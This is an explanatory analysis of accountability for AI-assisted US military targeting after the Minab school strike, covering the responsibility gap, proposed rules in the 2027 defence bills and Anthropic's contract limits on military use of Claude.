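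No public answer to these letters is known. The Pentagon could have replied privately or in classified briefings, but voters would still not know what it said. Nearly everyone who wrote the letters was in the minority party, which could not issue subpoenas by itself.

That could change in January, when Democrats take control and choose the committee chairs. A committee could then demand the inquiry's report, Maven's records and testimony from the officers involved. The administration could still resist by classifying the material or fighting a subpoena in court.

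Voters could judge the war in the November elections, but they couldn't judge the inquiry because it was unpublished. The Pentagon can't tell from the Republicans' defeats whether people were angry about Minab, oil prices or the war as a whole.

The United States has not officially apologized for the Minab strike. After the Kunduz attack, President Obama telephoned Doctors Without Borders to express regret. The clearest apology for Minab came from John Kennedy, a Republican senator with no role in the strike, who told reporters he was "just so sorry it happened". He called it a mistake and contrasted it with deliberate Russian attacks. But Sarah Yager, Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

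### The "responsibility gap"

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Maven doesn't launch weapons, so the version that matters here is about people and software sharing a decision. It can be set out in five steps:

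1. It is fair to blame someone for an error only if they knew or should have known about it and could have prevented it.
2. AI-assisted targeting divides a decision among analysts, software, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders.
3. Each of them can reasonably rely on the others, so nobody has both the knowledge and the power to prevent the error.
4. Software cannot be responsible for anything.
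5. Therefore nobody is answerable for the error.

The first claim is roughly right for criminal guilt, but a state can owe compensation without having a guilty mind. Even if everyone involved at Minab were innocent, the United States would still have to answer for what its forces did. The argument can therefore show at most that no individual is answerable.

The work at Minab was divided, and the analyst with the best information was not in the chain that approved the strike. But most of this would have been true without Maven, as the Belgrade bombing shows.

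The claim that everyone could rely on everyone else is the weakest part. According to Just Security, US doctrine requires targeting officers to review all sources of intelligence rather than accept an old code from a database, so an officer who trusted the label failed to do part of the job. If CNN's sources are right, commanders who bypassed the warnings knew something of the danger and had the power to order another check. The lawyers have a better excuse because, as Just Security concedes, a legal review based on the old label would not have revealed the mistake. It calls this more a systemic failure than an individual one.

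Software can't be responsible for an error, any more than an old map can. People still held the CIA responsible for the error it made using one in 1999.

The usual reply to the argument is that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. Just Security argues that, legally, verification cannot be delegated to an algorithm, so a targeting officer, lawyer or commander must remain accountable when the strike is approved. A commander who decides to trust Maven without checking can be judged on that decision. With the old target file, this reasoning works well for holding accountable anyone who saw a warning and carried on.

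Holding the approving officer responsible works less well for a general who has hundreds of approvals to make in a day. If the file showed a naval building and no warning, he could not have found the school by himself. Calling him responsible may then mean only that he gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Punishing him might satisfy the public, but it would leave the outdated entries in the database.

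Kumar's account of the duty to take precautions helps assign responsibility, because what is feasible depends on rank. An officer with two minutes per file can't order new satellite images of every old target, but a senior commander can, or can delay the attack until they arrive. The people who set the number of targets and the size of the staff may therefore bear more responsibility than the person who approved the target. Kumar also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that so-called mistakes often come from failures that leaders could have identified and predicted.

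For the Minab strike, accountability extends to whoever allowed old targets to go forward without a new check, and possibly to Hegseth and to Trump, who reportedly pressed for an overwhelming attack. Wanting a large attack isn't a crime, and it would be very hard in court to connect that demand to the strike on one building. Congress could still ask who decided the campaign could not wait and who knew the checks had been skipped.

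The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is also evidence against a simple link between AI and a responsibility gap. AI probably played a larger part there than at Minab, but the responsible person would be easier to find, because one analyst asked the question and passed on the answer. It is unknown whether the command disciplined that analyst. For assigning responsibility, the length of the decision chain and the quality of its records seem to matter more than how capable the software is.

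### Missing records and lost staff

Even if somebody was responsible for each step, outsiders cannot hold that person accountable without knowing who it was, and the Pentagon has not published the inquiry that could identify them. According to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting, sources told CNN that the Pentagon and Central Command were also classifying basic planning details that the armed services used to share. A Pentagon official replied only that the investigation was continuing.

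In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law of war cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after a deadly attack. That was a good reason for patience in March, but it is a weaker one nine months later, when the missing facts are mostly in files the Pentagon controls.

AI can make those files harder to interpret. Bo warns that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a system made a recommendation, and suggests better logs, including some that use blockchain to show later changes. For an old target entry, a plain record of who saw what and when would probably be enough. But the victims' families and most members of Congress can't use even a perfect log if it stays classified.

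The Pentagon has also lost most of the people whose job was to ask such questions. Lloyd Austin, the previous defence secretary, began a programme in 2022 to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Congress wrote one part of the programme, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. According to Kumar, the news organisation ProPublica found that the Pentagon under Hegseth had dismantled about 90 percent of this work. Hegseth also abolished teams that studied the civilian surroundings of possible targets and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

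Kumar thinks these cuts could be evidence of recklessness if they weakened the checks before the strike. That would be hard to prove in a criminal case, because the old label survived for years while the programme was still running. The cuts are easier to judge politically. Hegseth chose to make them, and an inspector general later found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties. The few staff who remain would have to trace the victims, deal with their families and advise on any payments.

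## Rules proposed for AI in targeting

Most people who want Congress to act after Minab are asking it to attach conditions to the Pentagon's AI funding, not to end military AI. They disagree about which conditions matter most. Several of their proposals are in drafts of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress had not finished by early December 2026.

### Who asks for what

Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, want a law on human control. In their June letter, they asked that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". They said the military could still use AI, because the rule would apply only to the decision to take a life.

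In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes a civilian stop rule. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often.

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for rules in the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026) goes further. It asks Congress to approve no funding that would contribute to violations of international law, and it objects to the cuts in staff who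 work on civilian harm. Amnesty is closer than the others to opposing the investment itself, since it has also backed the call for companies to stop supplying AI for the kill chain.

Most of the proposals in Congress came from Democrats. According to Arms Control Today, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June to ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own bills on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which the U.S. Congress lists as S. 4682, would require human judgement in AI capabilities as well as in autonomous weapons. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most important bill on 8 June. The bill text from Senator Coons's office (2026) would require operators to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.

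The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of the Coons–Reed text and large parts of Kelly's bill. It objected less to conditions on AI than the partisan votes on the whole defence bill might suggest. The draft defence bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June after heated debates about the Iran war, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. The full House passed the bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee notes that the House also arranged to attach it to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

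The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later as S. 4784. Democrats blocked it on 14 July, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with one approved only by a Senate committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee still cited S. 4784 in its summary of the November spending bill. No agreed final text was public by early December, so every provision below could change or disappear.

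The House provision on AI was section 1513 in the House Armed Services Committee's draft, though the number may differ in the bill the House passed. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the provision would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. It would also cover Maven because, according to Hudson, it would extend to software that supports or "materially" influences target development and recommendations to strike.

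The Senate text is longer and more detailed. The Senate Armed Services Committee says it would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. In Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. Section 1650 covers "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, which probably means that an AI-generated answer would have to show what material it came from.

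The table compares each proposed rule with the bills and applies it to the two errors. For the ship, the test is whether the rule would have stopped forces from preparing to board, since officials eventually called off the operation.

| Rule | Nearest provision in the 2027 bills | Would it have prevented the Minab strike? | Would it have prevented the ship operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of lethal decisions | House: section 1513 in the committee draft; Senate: sections 1647 and 1653 | Only if it guaranteed recent evidence | Probably not |
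| Maximum age for target data | None known | Probably | No |
| Independent testing before use | Senate: checks by the Pentagon's testing office | Possibly | Possibly |
| Logs for later review | Senate: records of target-selection data and logic | No | No |
| Source labels on AI outputs | Senate: section 1650 | Possibly | Probably |
| Pause and outside audit after grave harm | None; the Senate text has an incident record but no pause | No, but it might have prevented later errors | No |
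| Restored civilian harm staff | Senate: section 1046, a progress report | Possibly | No |
| Public reporting | None known on individual strikes | No | No |

### Human control

A law that only required a person to approve each strike would have changed little in either case, because people were already making the decisions.

Besides approval, the Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. This would help if a drone started attacking the wrong vehicles, but the missile at Minab apparently went where its planners had sent it.

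The version from Americans for Responsible Innovation could have made a difference, because "enough time and information" might include a recent picture of the building. But the letter does not define "enough". The Pentagon could argue that the existing target file met the standard, just as it can now argue that almost any arrangement is "appropriate". The House version would be more useful for investigating an error than for preventing one. If the Pentagon had to record who authorised each strike, investigators would not need months to find out who approved the Minab strike.

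The military would probably object that such a law is too rigid, a concern Basumallik and colleagues take seriously. They suggest that Congress could write the directive into law but let the Pentagon depart from parts of it when it has good reason. The Senate text does not make clear whether the directive's existing waivers for urgent cases would remain. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest a sunset clause, under which the rule would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. This would limit the damage from a badly written rule, but it would also give opponents regular chances to let a good one lapse.

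### A maximum age for target data

Under this rule, nobody could approve a strike on a fixed target unless someone had checked the site within a set period. It addresses the Minab error more directly than any other proposal. The imagery for the strike was reportedly seven years old, so even a five-year limit would have required a new check.

People had reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so it would have looked up to date if each review had reset the clock. The clock would have to start from the date of the latest evidence, such as a satellite image, and the reviewer would have to record what the evidence showed. The limit could also vary: a month might be right for a building in a town and a year for an isolated runway.

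The rule's obvious drawback is delay. If checking a site took half an hour, checking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would have taken 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. At the later average of 340 targets a day, it would have taken 17 analysts working ten hours each. That many analysts would be a lot for a headquarters short of staff, but not for a campaign that the Pentagon had weeks to prepare. These figures assume that recent images exist. Cloud, a lack of satellites or a sudden war could make the wait much longer, so the rule would need an exception for urgent targets, signed by a named commander.

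An age limit would have done nothing about the ship, because the cargo manifest wasn't out of date.

### Independent testing

The Senate text would give the job of testing AI systems to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to make sure that the systems perform as expected against enemies who adapt. It is separate from the developers, but Congress may give it much more work and less money. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

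Some testing is already compulsory. The 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year, so Maven easily qualifies. But January 2028 is almost two years after Minab, and the Pentagon would be assessing its own systems. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the threshold could exclude a powerful tool with only a few users.

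Testing might have helped in both cases, depending on what the testers tried. Maven could have passed a test of whether it recognised tanks and ships and still recommended the school. The testers would also have needed to include outdated entries for buildings and watch whether officers noticed them. For the ship, a test with cargo manifests and intercepted messages might have shown that the chatbot tended to invent suspicious contents, but that would have been useful only if the analyst was using an approved tool.

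The Pentagon's January strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their release, and officials would probably object that thorough testing makes this impossible. That might be true for targeting, but staff could start using a new model for travel bookings while testers were still checking whether it could read a manifest. The 2026 act also offers a precedent for making the Pentagon consider both sides, since it requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of lower security risks when it writes security rules for AI contractors.

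### Logs and source labels

A log records what data a system used, what it recommended and what people did next. The Senate text would require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A log would have made it easier to find out what Maven displayed for the school, or whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components, but it would not have prevented either error by itself.

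Source labels could work sooner, because people would see them before acting. The officers who received the report about the ship may not have known that a chatbot had helped to write it. A label saying that the cargo identification came from an AI tool's reading of a manifest would have given them a reason to check the manifest before aircraft took off. At Minab, a label might have shown that the description of the building came from an old database entry, but this would probably have helped less, since commanders had reportedly already bypassed more direct warnings.

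Full logs of how the United States chooses targets would show an enemy which sensors the military relies on and what they miss. This is a good reason to classify the logs, but cleared investigators and members of Congress could still read them. Labels carry less risk because they would mostly stay inside classified reports. However, they take up space and attention, and officers might stop noticing them if every document carried the same line.

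### A pause after grave harm

Hudson's stop rule could have prevented the Minab strike only if an earlier case had triggered it. One possible trigger was an American strike on a migrant detention centre in Yemen in spring 2025, which Amnesty International USA says caused dozens of civilian casualties. It is not publicly known whether AI helped to select that target. A stop rule would therefore depend on the Pentagon recording which strikes involved AI, which it could not do for its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

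The rule would have had more effect after Minab. A pause from 6 March, when Reuters reported that US forces were probably responsible, would have covered most of the first 38 days of the campaign, and staff could have used it to look for other old entries on the list. The rule would not have stopped the ship operation, because nobody had been hurt and suspending Maven would not have affected a chatbot in Hawaii anyway. The Senate's incident record would include near misses like that one but would not require anyone to stop using the tool.

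Military officials would strongly object to this rule. A pause during a war could expose their own forces, and an enemy might exaggerate civilian deaths or place troops near a school to get an American system switched off. Hudson answers by limiting the rule to credible evidence and comparable missions. After Minab, the Pentagon could have stopped using Maven to recommend fixed targets in towns while continuing to use it to warn pilots about missiles.

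Someone would still have to decide what counts as credible. If Central Command decided, it would be judging whether to suspend its own operations. An outside body would be more independent but might not get the evidence in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a milder proposal, which Hudson also cites, for militaries to review incidents and retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. The Pentagon would find this proposal easier to accept but also easier to ignore.

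### Civilian harm staff and public reporting

Restoring the civilian harm teams would bring back staff whose main job is to ask who lives, works or studies near a target. They might have recognised the school, but the chance is hard to estimate because the false label went uncorrected for years while the programme still had its staff. The teams would have had no reason to examine the cargo of a Chinese ship.

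The Senate bill does not restore the staff, but Section 1046 calls for a report on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out its own instruction on civilian harm. After such deep cuts, there may be little progress to report. Returning Central Command's civilian casualty team to its old size would take only nine people. Commanders might object that more reviewers would cause delay, but these reviewers could work on target files before a war begins.

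Public reporting would also come too late to stop an individual error, but it could change commanders' behaviour if they knew that the number of wrong targets would eventually become public. Section 1061 of the 2026 act, which covers waivers of the autonomous weapons directive, offers a practical answer to the usual objection that reports help adversaries. It requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified explanation within 30 days and allows it to put sensitive details in a classified annex. A similar notice for targeting errors could give the number of deaths, the type of mistake and the role of AI without revealing how any sensor works.

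Congress can also make the Pentagon deliver such reports by holding back money that officials care about. The Senate bill already limits travel funds for the defence secretary's office and for the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawmakers could tie a similar limit to the unpublished Minab inquiry, or apply one to part of the money for Maven.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Suppliers can also set limits by refusing to sell AI for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this with contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that existing law did not properly address what AI could do in surveillance.

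The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had excluded, but they objected to a private company deciding what the military could do. Both positions have some merit, because an AI company probably knows more than a general about when its model fails, but voters can't remove the company's chief executive.

On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" on 6 March, according to Amnesty International USA. That label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on American systems, so it was a strange response to a disagreement over contract terms. It also created work for other Pentagon contractors such as Palantir, which had to find a way to remove Claude from Maven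 during the war.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. After these rulings Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

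The military used Claude in the campaign against Iran as part of a system that recommended targets to people, which is neither domestic surveillance nor a fully autonomous weapon. Amnesty says the government ignored Anthropic's limits before the strikes, but the published evidence does not establish that.

For the same reason, the limits would not have prevented either error. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of them, Maven could still have recommended the school and a person could still have approved it. The analyst could still have asked a chatbot about the ship, and nobody has said whose chatbot it was. A supplier could write more useful terms, such as requiring a label on every intelligence report that its model helps to write, but it would have trouble enforcing them on classified networks.

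Contract limits also last only as long as the Pentagon needs the supplier that set them, and it now has eight to choose from for its most secret networks. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in June that if Congress did not act, contractors, technology companies and executive branch officials would set the rules. A law would apply to all eight suppliers, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers.
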